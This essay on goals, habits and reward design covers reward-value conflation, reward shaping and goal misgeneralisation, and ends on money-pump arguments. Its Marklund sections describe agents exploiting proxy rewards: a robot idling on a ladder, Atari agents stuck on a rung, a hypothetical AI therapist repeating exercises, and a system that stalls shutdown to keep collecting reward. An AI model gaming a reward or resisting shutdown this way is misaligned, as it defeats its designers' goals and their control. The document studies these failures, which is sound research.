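People also change their behaviour when an outcome loses its value, at least after moderate training. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment in which Valentin and colleagues taught people two actions that each produced a different food. The participants then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. In a test without food, they less often chose the action that had produced that food. Activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, also fell for that action, which suggests that this region represents the action's current value.

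Researchers can also devalue money by telling people that it has become worthless to them. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, people swiped left or right on a trackball to collect gold or silver coins, which went into separate virtual piggy banks. After 20 blocks of training, the researchers told them that one bank was full, then let them choose freely between the two swipes in a test without coins. Someone who works out the value of a swipe from the coin it produces should immediately stop swiping for the full bank's coins, while someone who relies on the swipe's past success may continue.

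It is much less clear that long training turns people's planned actions into habits in the laboratory. *A Sequential Sampling Approach* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people. Experiments may be too short to form habits. The coin task has 12 to 20 minutes of training in total, whereas a commuter may repeat the same route for years.

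In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers may also mistake goal-directed actions for habits when devaluation fails. If a participant doesn't quite believe that the silver bank is full, it is reasonable for them to keep collecting silver coins. The experimenter therefore has to check that the participant no longer wants the outcome before concluding anything from their persistence.

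*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* examines the question by comparing people. Participants first did a learning task that shows how much someone plans. In tasks of this kind, a choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another. Someone who only repeats rewarded choices will do so whichever place the choice led to. Someone who uses a model of the task will notice when a reward followed an unusual transition, and may switch to the option that leads to that place more often. Participants used a mixture of both strategies. Those who relied more on a model were later more sensitive to devaluation (p = .003), while reliance on past rewards showed no such relationship. This links planning to flexibility, but it doesn't prove that planning prevents habits, because people differ in many other ways.

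These experiments limit how far we can rely on the chain of reasons in de Font-Reaulx's account. He thinks neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the view that people calculate values from the consequences they expect. The evidence supports this for many choices. But if people choose some actions using cached values, an observer who infers a person's goals from those actions may attribute to them a goal they have already given up.

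### Why caching is worth its errors

An agent that recomputed the value of its actions before every choice would never keep pressing a lever for food it didn't want, but it would often take too long to act. With 10 possible actions at each of 10 steps, it would have to compare 10 billion sequences. An agent with good cached values compares 10 numbers at each step, or 100 in all, and avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts many steps ahead.

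A stored rule can even give better results than a fresh calculation when the agent's model leaves things out. Yudkowsky mentions people who always leave for the airport 30 minutes early, even on days when they see no reason to. Their forecast may include traffic but not a twisted ankle in the terminal. If a missed flight wastes 10 hours, the habit saves time overall as long as it prevents more than one missed flight in every 20 trips. A traveller who recalculated each time from only the delays they could think of might leave too late.

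The shortcut works as long as the regularity behind it holds. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details beneath it. Suppose someone wants to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, and has learned to value being inside the car. They could get inside by tearing off the door with a steam shovel. If they judged this plan only by the cached value, it would count as a success. They reject it because they want to be in the car in order to drive, and they would rather drive a car with its door on. In such a case, the agent has to set the cached value aside and calculate the expected utility of the actual plan.

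If an agent checked every cached value, it would lose the time that caching saves. Checking is a way of gathering information, so it is worthwhile only when it might change the decision and the expected benefit outweighs the effort. Suppose phoning the supermarket to ask about chocolate reduces utility by 0.1 and a wasted drive reduces it by 3. On an ordinary day, the chance that there is no chocolate may be 2%. Phoning would then avoid an expected loss of 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, which is less than 0.1, so the driver should go without phoning. If the radio reports an earthquake near the shop and the chance rises to 50%, phoning would avoid an expected loss of 1.5, so the driver should phone first.

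To use such news, the agent must know which of its values depend on it. A planner can find out from its model, and an agent with explicit subgoals can follow the links between them. A purely caching agent can't find out, because it has stored only a number. People are somewhere in between, since *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* suggests that we probably don't store the full history of how our values arose. Someone may want to ban guns as strongly as they want to save lives, without noticing that one desire came from the other. They can test this, much as outcome devaluation does, by asking whether they would still want a ban if it turned out not to reduce crime.

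## When means are treated as ends

Someone may want a gun ban in order to save lives, then forget that reason and want the ban as strongly as they want to save lives. They are now treating a means as an end. Designers can build the same mistake into an agent. A designer who knows that keys open doors may reward a robot for holding a key. A program that learns rewards by watching people may infer that they enjoy having keys because they carry them around. Both are examples of conflation, in which part of the value function ends up in the reward.

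For the robot that fetches a prize through a locked door, holding the key was worth 9 because the key led to a prize of 10. Suppose the designer gave the robot a reward of 9 at every step on which it held the key. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing still with the key forever would be worth 90, while going on to the prize would still be worth about 9. Standing still is worth more because the robot can collect the reward at every step, whereas the value function counts the coming prize only once.

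### How little conflation it takes

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a mixture. Let $r$ be the true reward, $V_*$ the value function of the best policy, and $\hat{r}$ the proxy reward. The proxy conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat{r}(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation, and at $\beta = 1$ the proxy is simply the value function. The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ allow for a change of scale, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which policy has the best average.

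Their main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". We can picture it as a robot in an orchard:

| State | In the orchard | True reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | Waiting on the ground | 0 | The ladder with probability $\epsilon$, otherwise the ground | The ground |
| Instrumental goal | Standing on the ladder | −1 | The fruit | The ladder |
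| Terminal goal | Picking the fruit | $M$ | The ground | The ground |

If $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the robot waits 100 steps on average before it can climb. A full round then takes an average of 102 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or 19/102 ≈ 0.19 per step. This is the highest average the robot can achieve. The lowest is −1 per step, which it gets by climbing the ladder and staying there.

Suppose the proxy gives the ladder +1 instead of −1, with the other rewards unchanged. A full round then earns a proxy reward of 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying on the ladder earns 1 per step. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore climbs the ladder, stays there and never picks any fruit. This earns the lowest possible true reward, although the proxy reward for the fruit is still 20 times that for the ladder. Any ladder reward above 0.198 has the same effect.

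We can also calculate how large $\beta$ must be. The ladder has almost as much value as the fruit because the fruit is only one step away:

| State | True reward | Value compared with the ground | Proxy at $\beta = 0.05$ | Proxy at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ladder | −1 | 18.63 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Fruit | 20 | 19.81 | 19.99 | 19.98 |

At $\beta = 0.05$, staying on the ladder has a proxy average of −0.02 and picking fruit has 0.20, so the robot still picks fruit. At $\beta = 0.1$, the averages are 0.96 and 0.21, so it stays on the ladder. The robot's choice changes at about $\beta = 0.061$.

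The robot's true average stays at 0.19 until that point, then drops to −1. The drop is sudden because every policy divides its time among three patterns: waiting on the ground forever, staying on the ladder forever, and going round. A mixture of patterns has an average between theirs, so it can't beat the best of the three. A small change in the proxy either leaves the best pattern in place or replaces it completely.

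Theorem 1 generalises the calculation. However small the degree of conflation, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, a policy that maximises the proxy will have a true average of −1 once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. For large $M$ and small $\epsilon$, the switch comes at roughly

$$\beta \approx \frac{1}{M} + \epsilon.$$

With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, a proxy that is 99.8% true reward and 0.2% value function is already on the edge.

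Marklund and colleagues trace this sensitivity to two properties of the environment. First, some state offers high reward, but the agent can't visit it often. Second, some state has high value and is easy to visit often, but its own reward is well below average. If either property is missing, the orchard robot behaves well. If fruit were always ripe, a round would take three steps and earn 21/3 = 7 per step by the proxy, far more than the 1 for staying on the ladder. If the ladder tipped the robot into the tree after one step, the robot could collect the extra reward only once per round.

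### Learning rewards from people who look ahead

For tasks that are hard to specify, designers often have a program learn the reward. They show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which clip they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers.

Suppose two clips show the robot with the locked door. Both begin at the start. In one the robot picks up the key, and in the other it stays where it was. Neither clip contains any reward, but a person who hopes to see the robot reach the prize will look ahead. To that person, holding the key is worth 9 and being at the start is worth 8.1. Marklund and colleagues assume that people choose according to the rewards in a clip plus the value of the state in which it ends. For clips that start in the same state and end in $s_1$ or $s_1'$, the chance of choosing the first clip is

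$$\sigma\big(V(s_1) - V(s_1')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here that is $\sigma(0.9)$, so the person prefers the clip with the key about 71% of the time.

The usual learning program assumes that people compare only the rewards in the clips. It models the probability of a choice as $\sigma(\hat{r}(s_1) - \hat{r}(s_1'))$, which is 71% only if the program rates the key 0.9 higher than the start. The true difference in reward is 0. The program has correctly learned how much more the person values one state than the other, but it has recorded that difference in value as a difference in reward.

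Theorem 2 states the general result that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if people choose in this way, each clip shows a single step, and the comparisons link all the states. Collecting more answers therefore doesn't correct the error, which comes from the program's assumption about how people choose. The theorem holds for any values people assign to states, including values based on false beliefs. If people wrongly think that a tool helps, the program will learn that having the tool is rewarding.

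In the orchard, a reward learned this way makes the robot stay on the ladder under very mild conditions. Theorem 3 requires only that

$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2},$$

which is about 1.01 when $\epsilon = 0.01$. The fruit hardly has to be worth more than the climb. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so a program that learns from them recovers some blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe errors there too, though their theorem covers only single steps.

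The same confusion can arise when a program watches what people do instead of asking them to compare clips. If it made the mistake de Font-Reaulx warns of and took Miriam's vaccination to be rewarding in itself, it could keep booking injections for her.

One remedy is for the program to assume that people look ahead, and to estimate reward and value separately. Marklund and colleagues think future systems may do this, but doubt that they can separate the two perfectly. In environments like the orchard, a little remaining confusion between reward and value would be enough to cause the error.

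### Stuck on the ladder

Marklund and colleagues take their evidence from a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. To finish the level in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder and get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level ended the game, so the agent could reach the goal only once, whereas it could stay on the rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent walked left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped at him and missed, which suggests that the learned reward also favoured near misses. Marklund and colleagues treat this as a separate fault.

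The results from these games fit the theory well, but nobody measured how much of the learned reward was value, so they illustrate the mechanism without testing it. They also come from small agents trained in 2018.

The paper's other cases are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A common treatment asks patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer periods. If the therapist's reward is based on professionals' choices between transcripts, it may get some reward each time a patient resists briefly. Once a patient is cured, they leave, and the therapist gets no more reward from them. It could therefore get the most proxy reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A provider would probably notice and correct this, but the system might then start repeating some other intermediate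 step.

A familiar worry is that an AI system will avoid being switched off because it needs to stay on to achieve its goals. Conflating means with ends could produce the same behaviour when the people in charge want the system to shut itself down. Steps towards shutdown would then have instrumental value, and if the reward treated that value as intrinsic, the system could keep collecting reward for those steps as long as it never finished shutting down.

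Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the three-state example, and have not yet proved a theorem for all environments with the two properties. They also expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value, so their definition of conflation is probably too strict for practice. Their work suggests that slight conflation can be disastrous, but the theory doesn't yet predict how often it will be.

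### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Designers often reward intermediate steps on purpose. An agent that receives nothing until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Giving it bonuses along the way, which is known as reward shaping, can speed this up, but badly chosen bonuses lead to the orchard problem. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

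The standard solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount, apart from discounting, when it moves back. Klassen's example is a cyclist who pays 1 for each step along a road, in either direction, and receives 100 at the end. We can compare three schemes for a loop of one step forward and one step back, without discounting:

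| Scheme | Forward | Back | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +3 for each step forward | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Potential rises by 3 per step | 2 | −1 − 3 = −4 | −2 |

The cyclist gains 1 from every loop with the plain bonus, so it earns more by riding back and forth forever than by finishing. With the potential, it still earns 2 immediately for a step forward, but a loop reduces its total reward by the same amount as it would without any bonus.

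The general proof relies on the same cancellation. Whatever route the agent takes, it gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. Only the potential of the starting state is left over, so for every policy $\pi$,

$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s),$$

where $V'$ is the value function with the bonuses. The subtracted amount is the same for all policies, so their order doesn't change. The best policy stays best, and a nearly best policy stays nearly best.

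This method also solves the orchard problem. The harmful proxy raised the ladder's reward from −1 to +1 at every step. If the designer instead gives the ladder a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0, the robot receives an extra +2 when it steps onto the ladder, −2 when it leaves, and nothing extra while it stands there. Staying still averages −1 and a full round still earns 19, so the robot picks the fruit.

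Designers can write useful potentials without knowing much about the best policy. On a grid, minus the distance to the goal will do, and Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, shows that it greatly speeds up training on a 10-by-10 grid. For a task in which the agent has to pick up four flags in order before reaching the goal, Klassen gives the potential

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t,$$

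where $n$ is the number of subgoals the agent has achieved and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to walk straight to the goal. If $t$ is 50, each flag raises the potential by 10, and the agent can't collect that bonus a second time.

The ideal potential is the value function itself. The best policy then has a value of 0 from every state, so a learner can recognise a good action from its immediate reward. The same function is harmful in the orchard because conflation rewards an agent for being in a valuable state. Shaping instead rewards it for moving to a more valuable one.

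That difference also explains a result from Knox and colleagues (2024). Marklund and colleagues report that agents in that study did poorly in their test environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The advantage of an action is how much worse it is than the best action available, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. Using the advantage as the reward preserves the best policies because the advantage is the true reward plus a shaping bonus with $V_*$ as the potential. When people judging clips respond to how good each action is, instead of how good the resulting state is, the learned reward could therefore be harmless if it matched the advantage exactly.

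Shaping with potentials preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. It also requires the designer to control the bonus separately from the reward. If a program has learned a single function from human choices, the instrumental part is already mixed in, and the designer has to identify that part before turning it into a difference of potentials. In an undiscounted task that can end in several states with different potentials, the bonuses may not cancel, because the agent keeps the potential of the state in which it stops. Some bonuses, such as a reward for seeing something new, depend on more than the states before and after a step. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any bonus that isn't a difference of potentials may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

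### Agents that collected too many keys

An agent can also pursue a means too far when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened, which used up one key, and nothing for collecting keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

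The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what it was trained to pursue. They suggest that the agent learned to seek keys because it found keys more often than it opened chests, and because collecting keys and opening chests were correlated in training.

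Unlike the orchard robot, which scores very well on an incorrect reward, the key collector scores badly on a correct one. No designer or learning program put the value of keys into the reward, so any conflation of means and ends happened inside the agent.

It is less certain that the agent valued keys intrinsically, because a cached value would produce the same behaviour. Every key in training led to a chest, so a high stored value for picking one up was accurate, and the agent did no further learning in the test mazes that could have lowered that value. The same difficulty arises with a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Langosco and colleagues claim only that key collecting is one plausible description of what the agent pursued.

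Their experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to reach a coin, shows that such descriptions can mislead. The agent had two parts: an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated the value function during training. The coin had always been beside a wall at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. The critic gave the highest values to being at the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Because the critic valued the wall while the actor kept moving right, no single goal described both.

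More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

The keys and chests task proved harder. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in revealing ones. With standard training, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training levels were revealing. This is partly because rare levels have little effect on the average score. If 1% of levels are revealing and a key collector loses its entire score on those, its average falls by only 1%, so training may never correct it.

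They therefore tested methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A key collector has high regret on the levels where its habit fails, so these methods choose those levels increasingly often until the agent changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In practice, the method has to estimate the best possible score. When a separate program calculated that score exactly, the most flexible method worked in all three of their environments, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the underlying levels was revealing. When the method instead used the best score the agent had achieved so far, it did worse on keys and chests than standard training. The agent rarely did well on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated both the best possible score and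 the regret on those levels.

The method also needs a correct reward. If a proxy reward conflated means with ends and rewarded the agent for holding keys, collecting every key would be the best policy under that proxy and would produce no regret.

A goal that an agent picks up in training can outlast the training that produced it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape. Most of the agents then went through a second stage with another object. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. They gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

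$$\sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big).$$

These scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences about situations they had not been trained for.

Agents trained to reach one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then red rings may have a stronger preference for red, and a weaker one for rings, than an agent trained only on red rings. This suggests that an agent trained in stages could keep seeking something from an early stage after it has stopped being useful. The experiment doesn't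 show a means turning into an end, because each object was already an end when the agent learned to reach it.

### Seeking information for its own sake

Information normally has only instrumental value, but an agent can't calculate that value in a world it knows almost nothing about. Designers therefore often reward an agent simply for encountering something new. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward because it comes from the agent's own learning process rather than from the task.

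Many such curiosity bonuses depend on how often the agent has visited a state. A simple form for state $s$ is

$$\hat{r}(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits. The bonus is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. When there are too many states to count, the agent can use prediction errors instead. In random network distillation, one neural network turns each observation into arbitrary numbers, and another learns to predict those numbers. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar observations, so the size of the error serves as the bonus.

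These bonuses generally aren't differences of potentials, and Yuan notes that they may change the best policy. They are usually less dangerous than the orchard proxy because they shrink. If the robot received a bonus of $2/\sqrt{N}$ for its $N$th step on the ladder, the bonus would offset the penalty for standing there through the fourth step, but not after that. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learned reward left one agent on the top rung of a ladder, but random network distillation far outperformed PPO, a standard training method, without the bonus. A count-based bonus for the ten-thousandth visit to a rung would be only 0.01.

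A shrinking bonus may run out before the agent has found what it needs. One remedy is to add a second bonus that resets at the start of each attempt, so that even a familiar room is worth visiting once per attempt. An agent trained with both bonuses was the first to achieve a positive score on the game *Pitfall!* without privileged information.

Some exploration bonuses never shrink. If a maze contains a television showing random pictures, an agent that is rewarded for prediction errors can stand in front of it forever, because it never learns to predict the next picture. One solution is to ignore features of the world that the agent's actions can't affect. Another is to reward the agent for what it learns instead of for how surprised it is, since the thousandth random picture doesn't help it predict the next one.

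There is still a good argument for having agents value means partly for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Singh and others, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more true reward when they are trained on a proxy for it. Evolution may have worked this way, since people want food and play for their own sake, and most eat without thinking about their descendants. These extra wants wouldn't help a perfect planner, but they may help an agent that can't see far ahead, as long as they remain good guides to what its designer wants.

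Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, builds the value of information into the rule for choosing actions. The theory treats perception and action as parts of one process, in which an agent tries to make its model fit what it observes. In a common version, it chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy,

$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln P(o)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{information gain}],$$

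where $P(o)$ is high for observations that the agent prefers. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and heads and tails are equally likely. Looking at it would provide an information gain of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, even if the result made no difference to anything the agent did later. An agent that maximised expected utility, and attached no utility to knowledge, wouldn't pay anything to look.

The designer of an active inference agent chooses whether it values information for its own sake. Supporters of the theory sometimes present the rule that makes it do so as a consequence of how the agent perceives. However, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, separate the theory's parts and find that its methods for forming beliefs and selecting actions also work with other objectives. One is empowerment, which rewards an agent for having more influence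 over what it will observe.

If the agent has no task, this choice doesn't confuse a means with an end, because the information serves no further end. If it has a task, its choice depends on how strongly it prefers success. Suppose it has time either to look under the cup or to pick up a prize that would raise $\ln P(o)$ by 0.5. It looks under the cup, because the 0.69 from looking is more than 0.5. If the prize would raise $\ln P(o)$ by 5, it takes the prize.

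## The case for valuing outcomes rather than actions

An agent that values outcomes can stand on a ladder forever because its reward is slightly wrong. A designer could avoid such errors by judging the agent's actions instead of their outcomes. The agent might follow a list of rules, copy what skilled people do, or receive a score from someone who approves or disapproves of each action. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call such objectives deontological and those that score outcomes consequentialist. In their formal definition, a consequentialist reward depends only on the outcome, so two policies that produce the same outcome in different ways earn the same reward.

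### Reaching beyond what people know

A designer who scores outcomes doesn't need to know how to bring them about. Marklund and colleagues give the example of curing cancer. Nobody can write down the rules for doing it or demonstrate it for a program to copy, but a designer could still reward an agent that did it.

People can reward an outcome without knowing how to achieve it, but an agent may need many tries to learn from that reward alone. Suppose the owner of a five-digit combination lock has forgotten the code. She can't show a robot how to open the lock, but she can reward it when the lock opens. A robot that tries the 100,000 codes in random order needs about 50,000 tries on average. If someone graded each digit separately, it would need at most 10 tries per digit, or 50 in all, but the grader would have to know the code already.

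Developers face a similar choice when they train AI systems to solve problems. They can score only the final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or score each step, which is called process supervision. Suppose a program simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. Under outcome supervision it gets full marks because the answer is correct, even though the method is invalid. The same happens when the trick turns 19/95 into 1/5. The trick fails on 12/24, where it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2, so a developer who scores only answers needs enough varied problems to expose it. Someone who grades the steps can reject it the first time, but they may also reject a valid step that they don't understand, which teaches the program to stay close to methods its graders know.

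Scoring actions by human approval can lead to better actions than imitation, because people often recognise a good action they would never have thought of. A chess player who would not have found a queen sacrifice may see that it wins once someone plays out the next four moves. But the player approves of the move because of its results, so the score still depends on a prediction of outcomes. The person makes that prediction instead of the program, which limits the program to actions whose results the person can foresee.

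Board games provide good evidence that a program can surpass human experts by learning from outcomes. AlphaZero and MuZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against themselves, and became stronger than any person who could have taught them.

Games, however, suit this method unusually well. A computer can tell immediately who has won, and it can play as many games as needed. By contrast, it may take five years to find out whether a cancer treatment has saved a patient, and a program that had to try a thousand treatments one after another would need 5,000 years. A designer would have to use a proxy reward that is quicker to measure, such as whether the tumour shrinks within a month, but a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer. Scoring outcomes therefore adds most to what an agent can do when a result is hard to produce but quick and easy to check.

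Copying demonstrations may work better where people can already do a task, as it did in the robot-arm experiments by Jia and colleagues. The agent in those experiments had little to gain from going beyond the demonstrations, and its predictions were poor. Marklund and colleagues also warn that outcome scores give a capable agent the freedom to find extreme strategies as well as cures.

### Changing the means when the facts change

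When a means stops working, an agent that values the end can drop it, while an agent that follows a fixed rule keeps using it until someone changes the rule.

Suppose two robots look after tomato plants. Watering the plants costs $1 a day. If nobody waters them and it doesn't rain, the damage costs $10. One robot follows the rule "water every evening". The other does whatever it expects to cost less, so it skips watering when it thinks the chance of rain is above 90%.

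| Weather | Chance of rain according to the second robot | True chance of rain | Daily cost of following the rule | Expected daily cost for the second robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rainy season | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 |
| Rainy season has ended early | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Over 30 days of the rainy season, the second robot loses 6 on average and the rule-follower loses 30. If the season ends early and the second robot doesn't notice, it loses 150 in the same time, while the rule-follower still loses 30. The forecast doesn't have to be exact, since a robot that believes the chance is 98% still does better than the rule-follower as long as the true chance is above 90%.

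The author of the rule could add an exception for rain, but would need others for when a neighbour's sprinkler already reaches the plants or someone has picked the last tomatoes. The robot that values healthy plants can handle all these cases without new instructions, provided its world model covers them. However, a rule such as leaving early for the airport can contain experience that the model lacks.

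The second robot could protect itself by tracking its mistakes. If it learned that rain follows only half of its 98% forecasts, it would treat such a forecast as a 50% chance and water the plants. It might even decide to water every evening, because that has the best expected outcome for a robot with bad forecasts. An agent that values outcomes can therefore adopt a rule when it knows its predictions are unreliable. It can't do this for errors it doesn't suspect, so a designer who does suspect them has a good reason to impose the rule.

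This flexibility comes from predicting outcomes when choosing, and training an agent on outcomes doesn't necessarily produce it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a correct reward for opening chests, but it still collected keys it couldn't use.

### Preferences that lead to a sure loss

A third argument for expected utility applies to any task. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the argument goes, someone can offer the agent a series of trades that it will accept one by one and that are certain to leave it worse off.

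Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay one cent each time to get the one it prefers:

| Trade | The agent now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | An apple | 0 |
| Apple and 1 cent for a banana | A banana | 1 cent |
| Banana and 1 cent for a carrot | A carrot | 2 cents |
| Carrot and 1 cent for an apple | An apple | 3 cents |

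The agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer. If its preferences stay the same, a trader can repeat the cycle 100 times and collect \$3. No utility function over the three foods fits these preferences, because it would require

$$u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{carrot}) > u(\text{banana}) > u(\text{apple}).$$

Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses money pumps to argue that preferences of this kind are irrational. In his opening story, a professor with circular preferences among three job contracts pays a dean \$20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the first contract again and has lost \$60.

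Inconsistent choices can be wasteful even if nobody exploits them. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs \$1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs \$100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save two more lives and have \$900,000 left over by doing the reverse.

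Yudkowsky argues that once no such rearrangement can save more lives, the administrator's decisions will fit some consistent price per life. For example, he may have accepted every option that cost less than \$500,000 per life and rejected every option that cost more. Options too large for his remaining budget can be exceptions. His decisions can fit a price even if he has none in mind and finds the idea of one offensive.

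Many writers on AI safety have used arguments like these to predict that a very capable AI system's choices should look as if it were maximising expected utility, because it would not throw away things it values. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides this argument into three premises: that an agent exposes itself to a sure loss if it violates any of the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, that advanced AI will avoid sure losses, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict its behaviour. He rejects all three, although he thinks weaker versions may hold.

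### Conditions that money pumps don't establish

Bales attacks the first premise through the Continuity condition. An agent can violate it by refusing to accept any risk, however small, of some terrible outcome. Such an agent would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, another to remove a 1% risk, another to remove a 0.1% risk, and so on. The agent gets something for its penny each time, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though its behavior may look foolish. No known money pump for Continuity involves a sure loss.

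Bales doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid such payments. A system that cares about wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and then pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. It would not have to give £100 to every stranger who threatened infinite suffering, because it could consider whether the stranger was lying and whether spending the money elsewhere would reduce the risk more. Bales suggests we could do without Continuity, since mathematicians have models of choice that don't require it. We could also keep it as a simplification and remember that we have assumed it.

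Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, similarly criticises Completeness. He reviewed the theorems cited for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a needless loss, and concluded that none supports it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but it doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show how an agent can accept bets that are certain to lose money overall, but they constrain only its beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect needless losses with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

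Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it always has to choose something, because an agent can lack a preference between two things in two different ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of \$10 will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the egg and the album would need the same number, and the egg with a dollar would then have a higher number than the album.

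A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent has the egg and agrees to swap it for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It then agrees to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either, and so it has lost a dollar. But the agent's preferences don't force it to make these swaps, and it can protect itself with a policy of never taking an option it likes strictly less than one it has turned down. After giving up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album, which it doesn't consider worse than the egg.

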